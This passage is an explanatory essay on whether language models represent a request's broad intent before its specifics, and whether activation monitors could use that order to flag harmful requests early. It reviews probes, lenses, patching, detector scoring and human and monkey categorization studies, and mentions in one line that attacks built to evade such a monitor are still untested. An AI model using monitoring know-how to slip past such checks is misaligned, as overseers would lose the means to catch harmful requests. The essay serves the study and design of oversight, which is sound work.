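# Do AI models settle the gist before the details, and can oversight use that order?

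## What gist, details and early mean

Coarse-to-fine processing is a pattern in which a system identifies the general kind of a thing before its specifics. Psychologists have long studied it in human vision, and researchers now look for it inside neural networks. If AI models follow the pattern, it could help the people who oversee them. Suppose a chatbot receives a message about getting into an office after closing time. At some point in the processing, the network's internal numbers may already show whether the message is about a break-in or lost keys, but not yet whether the building is the bank on the corner or the warehouse behind it. A monitor that reads those numbers at that point could raise an alarm before the network has formed a plan for any particular building.

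The gist is the category, topic or broad intent, which here is the break-in. The details, here the building, the door and the lock, separate one break-in from another. The proposal works only if the gist comes first and the gap between the gist and the details is long enough for somebody to act.

A partial version already exists. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes a way to translate the internal state of medical language models into words. In the translations, a safety concern appeared while a model was still processing a harmful request, but a refusal appeared only once the model was generating its reply. A monitor could in principle use that interval, though the paper lists attacks built to evade the monitor as a test still to be done. The order also differs from the one in the break-in case, because here an appraisal of the request came before a decision about the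 reply. The finding does not show whether the kind of harm was available before the specifics.

### How a language model processes text

Most current chatbots run on a transformer, a type of neural network that handles text in small units called tokens. A token may be a word or part of one. For example, one common model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which updates it. The numbers at a given layer and token position are called activations. The largest version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that is still a standard test subject, has 48 layers, 1,600 numbers per position and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

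A layer adds to the list and does not replace it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, the activations after layer ℓ are

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where the attention term brings in information from other token positions and the MLP term (for "multi-layer perceptron") transforms each position on its own. This running total is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, something that layer 5 writes can still sit there at layer 50 even if no layer in between does anything with it.

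Attention in these models covers only the text so far, so the activations at the word "building" can reflect everything before that word but nothing after it. The order in which gist and details appear can therefore come from the user's phrasing rather than from the network's processing. If a message mentions breaking in and gives the street address ten words later, any method will find the gist before the details.

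After the last layer, a final matrix converts the activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again. Each run is called a pass, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 passes.

### Reading activations and changing them

A readout is any method that infers something from activations or partial output before the final output exists. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier fitted to activations from labelled examples, such as requests about break-ins and requests about lost keys. The classifier is usually a weighted sum of the activations with a cut-off. If it labels new examples correctly, the activations at that layer contain information about the label. Fitting one probe per layer shows how readable the label is at each layer.

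A probe can also reach high accuracy without detecting the intent. It may respond to the word "lock" instead, or it may be flexible enough to fit nearly any set of labels. To control for the second problem, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the real probe.

The logit lens needs no labels. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It takes the activations from a middle layer and feeds them straight to the final matrix, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

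$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

Here LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, and W_U is the final matrix. The result is a ranking of next tokens at that depth. Given the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", GPT-2's intermediate layers favoured "oreceptor" before later ones converged on "oregressive". The post says that by the middle layers the model has usually "got the gist already", meaning that the eventual next token already ranks near the top, not that the model has settled the topic of a request.

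The plain lens fails on some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that on two of them its top guess was often just the input token, in more than half the layers. Where it did work it systematically favoured some words over others. The cause is that layers encode information in different formats, while the final matrix expects the last one. Their tuned lens therefore learns a correction for each layer:

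$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts the matrix A and the offset b until the lens's ranking comes as close as possible to the model's final output. This makes the tuned lens more reliable but also biases it toward the final answer. Barez and colleagues warn that a correction aimed at the final answer can hide intermediate steps, which would include a gist stage in the middle of a network.

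Unlike probes and lenses, which only read a model's activations, activation patching changes them. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites the activations at one layer and position with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts to "Paris", those activations were enough to produce the difference. If it stays at "Rome", the relevant information is probably elsewhere, or in several places at once.

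### Four clocks

"Early" needs a clock, and the literature uses at least four.

| Clock | One tick | What is left after an early reading |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | One layer's update within a pass | The rest of that pass, before a single token appears |
| Tokens | One token added to the answer | The rest of the answer |
| Denoising steps | One pass that turns noise a little further into a picture | The remaining passes, before the picture is complete |
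| Milliseconds | Time since a person or animal saw or heard something | The rest of the brain's response |

An order on one of these does not imply the same order on another. Suppose that on every pass, a network computes the part of speech of its next word at layer 10 and the exact word at layer 40. It could still open its answer with a full street address and give the plan for that address only later. The network would then settle the gist first by layers but the details first by tokens. The two kinds of early reading also give different amounts of warning. A reading at layer 10 comes only part of one pass before a reading at layer 40, whereas a reading at token 5 of a long answer leaves time to stop nearly all of it.

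*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction explicitly. The lenses track a prediction through the layers of one pass, while the paper's own method tracks the preferred final answer from token to token as the model writes. What counts as early also depends on how a model generates text. Some language models produce text by denoising, as image generators do, and *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used probes to track what could be read from one of them at each step. Over the denoising steps, probe accuracy rose from 57.9% to 60.2% for part of speech, from 59.8% to 62.3% for broad meaning category, and from 13.4% to 15.5% for the exact token. The coarse labels were far easier to read at every step, but all three accuracies rose by about two points, so this is weak evidence that the coarse labels arrived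 sooner.

Layers, tokens and milliseconds are different scales for "early". They can be linked, but the links have to be measured. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews work in which early layers of language models match the initial stages of language processing in the brain and later layers match more advanced ones. This match is a correlation for particular models and recordings, so it doesn't provide a general way to convert layers into milliseconds, let alone tokens.

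### Two meanings of coarse

Papers also use "coarse" to mean either blurry or broad, as in a broad category. In vision research it often means blurry. A photograph reduced to its low spatial frequencies keeps large patches of light and dark but loses edges and texture. *The neural bases of spatial frequency processing during scene perception* describes an experiment with hybrid pictures, such as a blurred city laid over the sharp outlines of a highway. When people saw a hybrid for 30 milliseconds, they mostly categorized it by the blurred scene; at 150 milliseconds, they mostly used the sharp one. People therefore used the blurry information first, but "city" and "highway" are equally specific answers, so the result doesn't show that people recognize broad categories before narrow ones.

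The other meaning is breadth of category. Researchers distinguish the superordinate level (animal), the basic level (dog) and the subordinate level (terrier). The gist in the break-in case is coarse in this sense.

The two meanings are related in human vision, which is why they are easy to confuse. In the experiments of *Object Categorization in Finer Levels Relies More on Higher Spatial Frequencies*, people sorted pictures of cars, ducks, pigeons, cats and dogs. They could sort heavily blurred images accurately at the superordinate level but needed finer detail for the basic and subordinate levels. *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations* proposes that the superordinate level is simply the one that crude early processing makes available.

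That link does not automatically hold for text. The closest equivalent of blur in a language model is a surface property such as the number of letters or words, which early layers tend to encode. A network that represents word length before meaning is going from low-level to high-level features. It has not computed the gist ("this is about a break-in") before the detail ("this is about the bank on the corner"), and knowing this order would not help with monitoring.

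### Three senses of settled

Even when the clock and the kind of coarseness are specified, "the model has settled the gist by layer 8" can mean three things. The gist may be readable (a probe can recover it), in use (changing it changes the output), or stable (later computation no longer reverses it).

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, found a wide gap between the layer where probes could best read information and the layers where the model used it. They had an 80-layer model play both sides of 28 planning conversations between people of four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, and looked for where it represented its partner's expertise. Probes did best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% for guessing. The researchers then patched in the difference between the model's representations of two levels, such as professor and student, and measured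 the effect at the last layer on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete transfer). The effect was 0.01 when they patched layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36. By layer 40, transfer was nearly complete, but probes could barely read the expertise. Measuring the effect with a probe at the last layer is a weakness, since probes did poorly in deep layers, but a check that used no probe put the transition in the same place. The study covers only one model and a small set of synthetic conversations.

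The mismatch can go both ways within a single network. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image model to count black shapes. In the middle layers, patching the activations at one shape could flip the count from 1 to 2, even though probes recovered the count poorly there. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching the activations there had no effect.

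On the layer clock, a model's top-ranked token is stable once it stays the same through every remaining layer. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) calls this saturation. In one of its GPT-2 examples, the word "toy" saturates at layer 44 of 48. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a very common word ranks first after the first layer, later layers replace it about 80% of the time.

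Zhang and colleagues measure commitment in tokens. They define it as the first point at which the model's preferred answer matches its eventual one, with a confidence of about 88% or more, and does not flip again before the answer becomes visible. They asked a small model whether the sum of four numbers was even and had it write a few lines before its verdict. The verdict appeared around token 43 on average, and the preference had been stable since about token 26. Across their main variants, the preference settled 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared.

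Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found less encouraging results on sums of four and six digits. Models could often answer correctly straight from the question. But when Dalton cut their written reasoning short at successive points and demanded an answer, the answer was correct by the halfway mark and stayed correct in at most 19% of cases in any condition. Dalton acknowledges that interrupting a calculation may itself draw out a partial result. Still, answers available at the start were mostly unstable, and Dalton warns against treating an early, confident probe result as proof that a model has committed to an answer.

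Which sense matters depends on what the overseer wants to do. An alarm needs only a readable gist, which is why Barez and colleagues accept probes for detection. Steering the model away from the harm requires changing activations that the model is using. Cutting off or reporting a user requires something closer to stability, which is the hardest to establish in time because both definitions of it depend on the finished output.

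### Scoring a detector

Reports on such alarms often use two numbers. The first is the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. For example, if a detector gives three harmful requests the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four harmless ones 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve ways to pair a harmful request with a harmless one. The harmful request scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that scores every harmful request above every harmless one gets 1.

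The operator must also choose a threshold for raising alarms. At 0.5, this detector flags two of the three harmful requests and one of the four harmless ones. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags, is therefore 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three harmful requests at the same false positive rate, while raising it to 0.75 removes the false alarm and still catches two harmful requests. Changing the threshold doesn't affect the AUROC, which is 0.92.

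*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that reads a model's activations while the model works. At a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful stretches in held-out sessions. Whether a 5% false alarm rate is low depends on how rare harm is. If a service receives a million requests, a thousand of them harmful, a detector that catches 93% of the harmful requests and flags 5% of the rest raises about 930 correct alarms and nearly 50,000 false ones.

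## How to tell which comes first: lessons from human categorization

Since the 1970s, psychologists have timed how quickly people recognize broad and narrow categories, and the order they find depends on the task. In the classic result, people are fastest at the middle level. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, called this the basic level and argued that it carries the most information and separates everyday things most clearly. Dogs share a shape and many visible parts, while animals as a whole share few. Narrower categories are harder to tell apart, since a terrier looks much like a spaniel. When people name a picture freely, they tend to say "dog", not "animal" or "golden retriever". In a timed task, people read a label such as "animal", "bird" or "Northern Cardinal", then saw a picture and judged whether the two matched. They answered fastest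 for labels at the level of "bird".

Vanmarcke, Calders and Wagemans (2016), in *The Time-Course of Ultrarapid Categorization*, say this work led to the stronger belief that people must know something is a dog before they can label it an animal. If language models worked that way, no monitor could read the gist before the details.

In *Forest Before Trees* (1977), published a year after Rosch's paper, the psychologist David Navon showed people large letters composed of small ones, such as a big H built from little S's. They identified the large letter before the small ones. This result is compatible with Rosch's, although the two seem to conflict, because Navon's order runs from large to small in space, not from broad to narrow in meaning. The H and the S are equally specific, like the blurred city and the sharp highway.

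### Spotting the animal before the dog

Evidence that people recognize an animal before they recognize a dog came from tasks that gave them no time to put what they saw into words. In the experiments in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, a photograph of a natural scene appeared for 26 milliseconds, and people had one second to lift a finger from a button if it contained a target. In some blocks of trials, the target was any animal. In others, it was a bird for one group of 18 people and a dog for another group of 18. No participant saw the same photograph twice, but across participants the same bird and dog pictures were targets in both the broad (animal) and narrow (bird or dog) tasks, so the target pictures could not explain a difference between the tasks. Half of the photographs contained a target, and in the bird and dog blocks, half of the photographs without a target showed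 other animals.

One group took 394 ms on average to respond to animals and 434 ms to respond to birds. The other took 386 ms for animals and 452 ms for dogs. The broad decision was 40 to 65 ms faster and slightly more accurate. People correctly responded to 98.5% of the bird pictures when looking for animals and to 97.2% when looking for birds. The fastest reliable responses also came 40 to 50 ms earlier for animals, so the gap did not come only from a few slow answers.

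The extra time may have gone into telling birds or dogs from other animals. Other animals caused 90% of the false alarms in the bird task and 95% in the dog task, while people correctly ignored at least 99% of the photographs without animals. Resemblance also mattered. Bears set off a false alarm 38.5% of the time in the dog task but only 6% of the time in the bird task. Insects and sea animals caused false alarms in the bird task but few in the dog task.

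The researchers then tested 14 more people and varied how many of the non-targets were animals.

| Task | Non-targets | Mean reaction time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an animal? | No animals | 395 ms | 94.8% |
| Is there a dog? | No animals | 391 ms | 96.4% |
| Is there a dog? | Half other animals | 459 ms | 92.3% |
| Is there a dog? | All other animals | 478 ms | 90.1% |

People spotted dogs as fast as they spotted animals when they had no other animals to reject. The instruction and the category stayed the same, and only the non-dog items changed.

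Both sides of the later dispute can explain this. If broad categories come first, people in the condition with no other animals could lift their finger as soon as they saw any animal, because every animal was a dog. If broad decisions are just easier, telling a dog from a building is about as easy as telling an animal from a building. Either way, the name of a category doesn't determine what a test measures, because people can pass a "dog" test with no other animals in it just by recognizing an animal.

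### Does faster mean earlier?

The paper interprets its results as showing a brief period when people can tell that something is an animal but not yet which one. It leaves open whether people must recognize an animal before they can recognize a dog, or whether both processes start together and the broad category finishes sooner. The second possibility comes from parallel distributed processing, a theory that models knowledge as activity spreading through a network of simple units. On this theory, activity runs from broad to narrow, but the word "dog" becomes fully active faster than the word "animal" because dogs resemble one another more than animals do. That would explain why people do better with the broad category after a glance but with the basic level when they have to find a name.

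Vanmarcke and colleagues also found a consistent advantage for the broad level when they tested 136 people on accuracy instead of speed, with pictures that lasted 16 to 80 ms before a scrambled pattern replaced them. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2016), in *Superordinate Level Processing Has Priority Over Basic-Level Processing in Scene Gist Recognition*, showed 16 people two scenes at once and asked whether both belonged to the same basic category, such as street or mountain. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.75 when one scene was natural and the other man-made, but 0.54 when both were man-made. The researchers concluded that people process the broad level first. But a street also looks less like a forest than like a highway, so people may have scored higher on the mixed pairs simply because those scenes were easier to tell apart.

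That objection is central to the opposing view. In *The timing of visual object categorization*, a review of this literature, Mack and Palmeri (2011) write, "Fast simply means fast, it does not mean first." One decision can take longer than another because its evidence is weaker, even if the brain starts gathering evidence for both at the same moment.

They point to earlier work that had confused the two. In 2005, Grill-Spector and Kanwisher reported that people can tell an object's basic category as soon as they detect the object. Some of their evidence came from people and cars, which belong to different superordinate categories. Bowers and Jones later found that, with dogs as the target in both cases, people could tell dogs from buses as fast as they could detect an object, but took longer to tell dogs from cats.

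Praß, Grimsen and colleagues (2013), in *Ultra Rapid Object Categorization*, showed sixteen people each picture for 30 ms and had them choose between two categories. With the object on a plain grey background, people took 459 ms to classify animals in the animal-or-vehicle task and 519 ms to classify them as dogs or cats, a gap of 60 ms. They took 469 ms to classify vehicles in the animal-or-vehicle task and 479 ms in the car-or-bus task, a gap of only 10 ms. People were faster at the broad level overall, but how much faster depended on which narrow pair the experimenters had picked.

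Another kind of experiment, the signal-to-respond procedure, separates a late start from slow progress. A person sees a picture and must answer the moment a signal sounds. By varying when the signal sounds, researchers can plot accuracy against time and see when it first rises above guessing, how steeply it climbs and where it levels off. If subordinate recognition had to wait for basic recognition, its curve should start to rise later. Mack and Palmeri report that the two curves started to rise at the same time and differed only in slope and final height. This is the most direct evidence in their review against fixed stages, but it compares the basic and subordinate levels, so it does not settle whether people start to recognize "animal" before "dog".

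The order also changes with conditions, which is hard to explain with fixed stages. Mack (2011), in *The Dynamics of Categorization*, found that the broad level has the advantage when exposures last about 25 ms and people look for the same target over a long block of trials. With more time to look, the basic level regains the advantage. Exposure time cannot be the whole explanation, since other researchers found a broad advantage with unmasked pictures shown for up to half a second. Repeating the target matters too, as Vanmarcke and colleagues cite work in which the broad advantage disappeared when the target category kept changing. Experience also has an effect. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts categorize things in their own field as fast at the subordinate level as at the basic level. In monkeys, Dehaqani, Vahabie and Esteky (2016) found neurons that represented mid-level categories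 such as faces before broader ones.

People also don't always recognize the kind of scene before the things in it. *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* (Crouzet, Joubert and colleagues, 2012) used eye movements, which are faster than button presses, and found that people could detect an animal before they could categorize its surroundings. Broad categories such as "animal" may even compete with basic-level ones such as "dog". The Mack Lab describes a 2022 experiment in which a mask disrupted broad categorization very early, but broad categorization recovered when the mask began to impair the basic level. The lab takes this as possible evidence of competition between the two levels, which would fit neither a fixed sequence nor two independent decisions.

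### Reversing the order by choosing the pictures

If broad decisions come first because they are easier, making them harder should reverse the order. Sofer, Crouzet and Serre (2015) tested this with photographs of scenes in *Explaining the Timing of Natural Scene Understanding with a Computational Model*. They needed a measure of difficulty that did not depend on people's reaction times, so they used a simple computer model. It summarized each photograph by the strength of its edges at four scales and eight orientations in each cell of a 4-by-4 grid, which gives 512 numbers. A classifier then used those numbers to learn each task, such as telling man-made scenes from natural ones. They measured a photograph's difficulty by how often the classifier got it wrong after training without it.

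These scores predicted human performance. Eight people saw each scene for 7 ms and had half a second to call it natural or man-made. Each person was faster and more accurate on photographs that were easy for the classifier. In published data on 105 pairs of scene categories, the correlation between the model's scores and people's ability to tell the pair apart was 0.64.

For the main experiment, the researchers looked for sets of photographs that would favour one level or the other. One group of 12 people saw natural scenes of beaches, fields and coral reefs, and man-made scenes of alleys, streets and skyscrapers. Another 12 saw natural scenes of beaches, icebergs and deserts, and man-made scenes of alleys, amphitheatres and highways. Both groups did a broad task, judging whether a scene was man-made or natural, and a narrow one, judging whether a natural scene was a forest. The table gives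 mean reaction times and sensitivity, which measures how well people separate two categories, with 0 meaning they are guessing.

| Photographs chosen to favour | Man-made or natural? | Forest or other natural scene? |
|---|---|---|
| The broad task | 356 ms, sensitivity 2.31 | 364 ms, sensitivity 1.44 |
| The narrow task | 376 ms, sensitivity 1.85 | 357 ms, sensitivity 2.28 |

In the second group, the narrow decision was 19 ms faster and also more accurate. Every photograph in the forest task was natural, so people could not have solved it by detecting the broad category, as they could in the dog task with no other animals. Sofer and colleagues conclude that people can start the narrow categorization before they finish the broad one.

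The experiment is not quite as decisive as that, because forests appeared only in the narrow task. Nobody measured how soon people could tell that those same forests were natural, and a defender of broad-first processing could argue that they knew this even before they recognized the forests. The animal experiments avoided this problem by using the same bird and dog pictures at both levels. The reversal does show that the choice of examples can create a difference in reaction time between two levels, and that this effect can be large enough to reverse which level is faster.

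### How a gap can arise without stages

The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions, treats a choice between two answers as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts at zero and on average moves toward the correct answer at a rate v, but random fluctuations push it back and forth. The person answers correctly if the total reaches +a first and incorrectly if it reaches −a first. Reaction time is the time the total takes to reach either boundary, called decision time, plus non-decision time, which covers taking in the picture and moving the finger.

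With the noise set to one unit, the mean decision time in seconds is

$$T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows. When the evidence is strong, tanh is close to 1, so the formula is approximately distance divided by speed.

Suppose the threshold a is 1 in both tasks, and evidence accumulates at a rate of 2 for "animal" and 1.75 for "dog", because dogs are harder to tell from the alternatives. Then

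$$T_{\text{animal}} = \frac{1}{2}\tanh(2) \approx 0.482 \qquad T_{\text{dog}} = \frac{1}{1.75}\tanh(1.75) \approx 0.538$$

The means are 482 and 538 ms, so the animal decision is 56 ms faster, which is within the 40 to 65 ms range that people showed. Yet both decisions start at the same moment, and neither depends on the other. The model also predicts that the dog decision is slightly less accurate. The chance of reaching the correct threshold is 1/(1 + e^(−2av)), or 98.2% for the animal decision and 97.1% for the dog decision. These numbers are illustrative and not fitted to the experiments, in which the entire reaction time was shorter than these decision times.

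Suppose instead that the rate is 2 in both tasks, but the dog decision has to wait 56 ms for the animal decision to finish. The means are again 482 and 538 ms, so telling the two accounts apart requires looking at accuracy and the full distribution of reaction times. A delay slows every response by the same amount and doesn't affect accuracy, while a lower rate reduces accuracy and delays the slow responses more than the fast ones.

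*The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations* found some support for both explanations. Accuracy fell in the narrow tasks, as a lower rate predicts, but the extra time was about the same for fast and slow responses, as a delay predicts. Varying the non-targets gave evidence against a fixed delay, though. People had to tell dogs from other animals whether half or all of the non-targets were other animals, yet their earliest reliable responses came at 280 ms with half and 320 ms with all. An extra stage of constant length would not explain the 40 ms difference.

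Poncet, Batziou and Chakravarthi (2025), in *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required*, fitted a drift-diffusion model to the decisions of twenty people. Participants saw each picture for 150 ms and judged whether it contained an animal or, in other blocks, a bird. The non-targets were vehicles in the animal blocks and a mix of vehicles and other animals in the bird blocks. People were again faster and more accurate in the broader, animal task.

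The rate of evidence differed between the tasks, but the fitted threshold did not differ reliably, so people were not simply being more cautious about birds. For animals other than birds, the rate was clearly lower in the bird task, where people had to reject them. It was also lower for birds, though that result was borderline. For vehicles, the rate was higher in the bird task, and people classified them more accurately than in the animal task. The vehicle result is hard to reconcile with the idea that narrow questions always take an extra step. A truck is further from being a bird than from being an animal, so the narrower question was easier to answer about a truck.

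An extra stage before the decision would most naturally lengthen non-decision time. Non-decision time did not change reliably for birds or vehicles, but it increased for other animals. The researchers attribute the increase to the change in the required answer, from "yes" in the animal task to "no" in the bird task. That is plausible, but it means the rate of evidence does not explain every difference between the tasks. The fit is also limited because the standard model assumes a constant rate within each decision. If fine detail reached the decision later than coarse detail, the evidence for "bird" would be weak at first and strong afterwards, and the model could represent this as a lower average rate.

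Poncet and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) and trained classifiers to identify from it which kind of picture a person was seeing. This part of the study included 17 of the 20 people. In both tasks, the classifiers could distinguish non-bird animals from vehicles starting about 120 ms after the picture appeared. They could distinguish birds from other animals starting at about 140 ms in the bird task, but barely at all in the animal task, apart from a brief moment around 360 ms. This difference between the tasks became reliable at about 245 ms.

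The bird task shows that the brain can tell a bird from a dog sooner than the animal task alone would suggest. In the animal task, the broad distinction appeared early and the narrow one appeared late or not at all, because the task did not require it. A reading of a network's activations could mislead in the same way.

### Finer categories need finer detail

Difficulty may not explain the whole broad advantage, because the information that broad categories depend on may arrive sooner. *Object Categorization in Finer Levels Relies More on Higher Spatial Frequencies* reports experiments in which people saw each picture for only 12.5 ms, followed by a mask. Some pictures were heavily blurred, and others kept only intermediate or fine detail. The heavily blurred pictures were enough for categorizing at the superordinate level, but not at the two finer levels. Accuracy at those two levels rose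 as the detail became finer, and with only fine detail, accuracy was similar at all three levels.

Reaction times increased at every level as the detail got finer. Together with the experiment on blurred cities and sharp highways, this suggests that the broad category may come first because the visual system processes coarse detail sooner, and coarse detail is enough to recognize something as an animal but not as a duck.

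The researchers then gave the same filtered pictures to two computer models of object recognition. Both models compare small patches of an image with patches from training images, then assign the label of the most similar training image. Neither model simulates the order in which the brain receives coarse and fine detail, yet their accuracy followed the human pattern. The link between category level and detail therefore comes from the pictures rather than the brain. Any system that processes such pictures could show this link, but only a system that uses coarse detail before fine detail would recognize the category levels in a corresponding order.

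However, the finer levels in this study were also harder, because the alternatives became more alike at each step. The "animal" task was to tell a duck, pigeon, cat or dog from a car. The bird task was to tell a duck or pigeon from a cat or dog, and the subordinate task was to tell ducks from pigeons. An animal is easy to tell from a car by its blurred outline, but telling a real dog from a statue of one might be much harder. The distinction between living and non-living things is also broad, yet it could easily depend on fine detail.

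The two sides partly agree about what information becomes available early. Mack and Palmeri accept that coarse shape or colour may become available quickly and speed up decisions that need nothing more. But they deny that people must identify the broad category before they can identify more specific ones. To give an early warning, a monitor needs the gist to be readable before the details, whether or not the details depend on it.

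Difficulty matters more. If the gist comes first only because it is easy to distinguish, its lead may shrink or disappear in hard cases, where a monitor would be most useful. A message about a break-in is easy to distinguish from a cake recipe, but a message from a burglar and one from an owner who has lost the keys may share most of their words.

### Matching the difficulty

An order test should therefore use broad and narrow discriminations that are equally difficult. Otherwise the easier one will usually appear to come first, whatever the order of processing. Suppose people guess at 50% accuracy on both a broad and a narrow decision until 200 ms. Accuracy then rises in a straight line until 600 ms, where it levels off at 98% for the broad decision and 80% for the narrow one. If a researcher counts a category as recognized once accuracy reaches 75%, the broad category is recognized at about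 408 ms and the narrow one at about 533 ms. The broad category appears to lead by 125 ms, although accuracy on both decisions began to rise at the same time and levelled off at the same time. A comparison of probes across a network's layers can go wrong in the same way.

Researchers should match the two tasks on final accuracy, measured with as much time or processing as the system normally gets. Matching them on early accuracy would remove the difference the test is meant to detect. Once both accuracy curves level off at about the same height, researchers can compare when each one rises above chance and how fast it climbs.

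To match the two tests in difficulty, it is usually better to make the broad test harder than to make the narrow test easier. The narrow test has to compare members of the same broad category, and making it easier by dropping that comparison, as in the dog task with no other animals, turns it into a second broad test. In the break-in case, the gist test would compare burglars with locked-out owners, not with people asking for recipes, and the detail test would compare break-ins at the bank with break-ins at the warehouse. Both tests should use the same messages as far as possible, while the system is doing the same task, because Poncet and colleagues found that changing the task can make a distinction appear or vanish.

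The result from a single matched pair could still depend on which pair was chosen. Sofer and colleagues' method suggests a stronger check that includes pairs where the broad discrimination is the harder one. If the gist still appears first on those pairs, the reason cannot be that it is easier to discriminate.

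## What brain recordings show about the order

Recordings of brain activity can show directly what information the brain held 100 ms after a picture appeared, which reaction times can't. Researchers test how well they can tell what a person or animal is looking at from the activity at each moment, as Poncet and colleagues did with EEG, much as they test a network with a probe at each layer.

### Face first, then whose face

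*Global and fine information coded by single neurons in the temporal visual cortex* (Sugase et al., 1999) contains an often-quoted result in favour of a gist-first order. Sugase and colleagues recorded single neurons in the temporal cortex of macaque monkeys as they looked at geometric shapes and at monkey and human faces with various expressions. The temporal cortex handles the later stages of object recognition.

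The researchers used information theory to measure how much a neuron's firing narrowed down what the picture was. A neuron that fires equally for everything gives zero bits of information, while one that perfectly separates two equally common classes gives one bit. They tracked this information over time for the broad class (monkey face, human face or shape) and for the identity or expression of a face. Information about the broad class began about 91 ms after the picture appeared, and information about identity or expression began at about 142 ms, on average 51 ms later.

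Single neurons carried both kinds of information, so the gap did not come from comparing a fast brain area with a slow one. Sugase and colleagues speculate that the early signal works as a "header" that prepares other areas for the details. They did not test whether any area uses it that way, but a 2006 experiment suggests that such early activity affects behaviour. When Afraz and colleagues electrically stimulated face-selective sites in monkeys' brains between 50 and 100 ms after a picture appeared, the monkeys became more likely to judge that it showed a face.

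The difficulty objection applies here too. Two monkeys' faces are far more alike than a monkey's face and a square, so part of the 51 ms could arise because the faces are harder to tell apart, rather than because the brain starts on that task later.

### A code that switches

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found a change that a difference in difficulty alone would not produce. They recorded from two face patches, ML and AM, which are small regions of the macaque temporal cortex rich in cells that respond to faces. ML lies further back than AM. Three monkeys looked at photographs of human faces and other objects, each shown for 150 ms, while probes recorded hundreds of cells at once. The main set contained 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects.

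To describe what a cell responds to, the researchers first turned each picture into numbers. They ran it through AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, and compressed the 4,096 activations of a late layer into 60 features. They then used linear regression to predict each cell's firing rate r from those features:

$$r \approx \bar{r} + c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + \dots + c_{60} f_{60}$$

Here r̄ is the cell's average rate, the f's are the picture's features and the c's are the weights that best fit the cell's responses. The weights form the cell's preferred axis, the direction in feature space along which its firing increases. In Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible*, a news article about the study, Shi compares this axis to a ruler that gives some features more weight than others.

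The researchers fitted each cell's axis in feature space twice, once using its responses to objects and once using its responses to faces. The two axes would match if the cell encoded objects and faces in the same way, but over the response as a whole, they did not. Object axes consistently pointed toward the part of feature space where faces lie, so the cells fired more for objects that looked more like faces, which is useful for detecting faces. Face axes pointed in many directions, and neither axis could predict a cell's responses to the other kind of picture.

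Repeating the fit in 20 ms windows explained the mismatch. Between 50 and 100 ms, the face axis lined up with the object axis, so the cells were encoding both kinds of picture in the same way. Around 100 ms, the face axis changed direction across the population. The change took less than 20 ms, and the axis had settled by about 118 ms. Along the two leading features, 62% of cells in ML clearly reversed their tuning, so faces furthest in the "face" direction went from producing the most firing to producing the least. In AM, 57% of cells reversed, somewhat later. These analyses concentrated on face-selective cells that the linear model could predict (in one monkey, 151 of the 563 ML cells), so the percentages do not describe every neuron in the area.

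Objects did not trigger the switch, even when the cells responded strongly to them. Pictures of animal bodies without faces made the cells fire more than some faces did but did not change the axis, while some degraded faces that made the cells fire only weakly still changed it. This is evidence against the idea that the switch happened because the cells tired after firing hard. Many cells recorded outside the face patches also changed their tuning for the pictures they responded to most, but the change was usually weaker and less consistent.

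### What the switch did for telling faces apart

As the reversal occurred, cells also became sensitive to new features. One cell began to respond to a combination that included the distance between the eyes and the shape of the chin. Across the population, capturing 90% of the variation in responses to faces took 79 dimensions before the switch and 91 afterwards.

To test whether this helped distinguish individuals, Shi and colleagues tried to reconstruct each face from brain activity. Linear decoders estimated a face's features from the cells' responses, and an image generator turned those features into a picture. One decoder used early activity (50 to 100 ms in ML), another used late activity (120 to 170 ms), and a third used the same total time split between an early and a late window. The researchers then used a face-recognition network to measure which of the three reconstructions was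 closest to the best picture the generator could make of that face.

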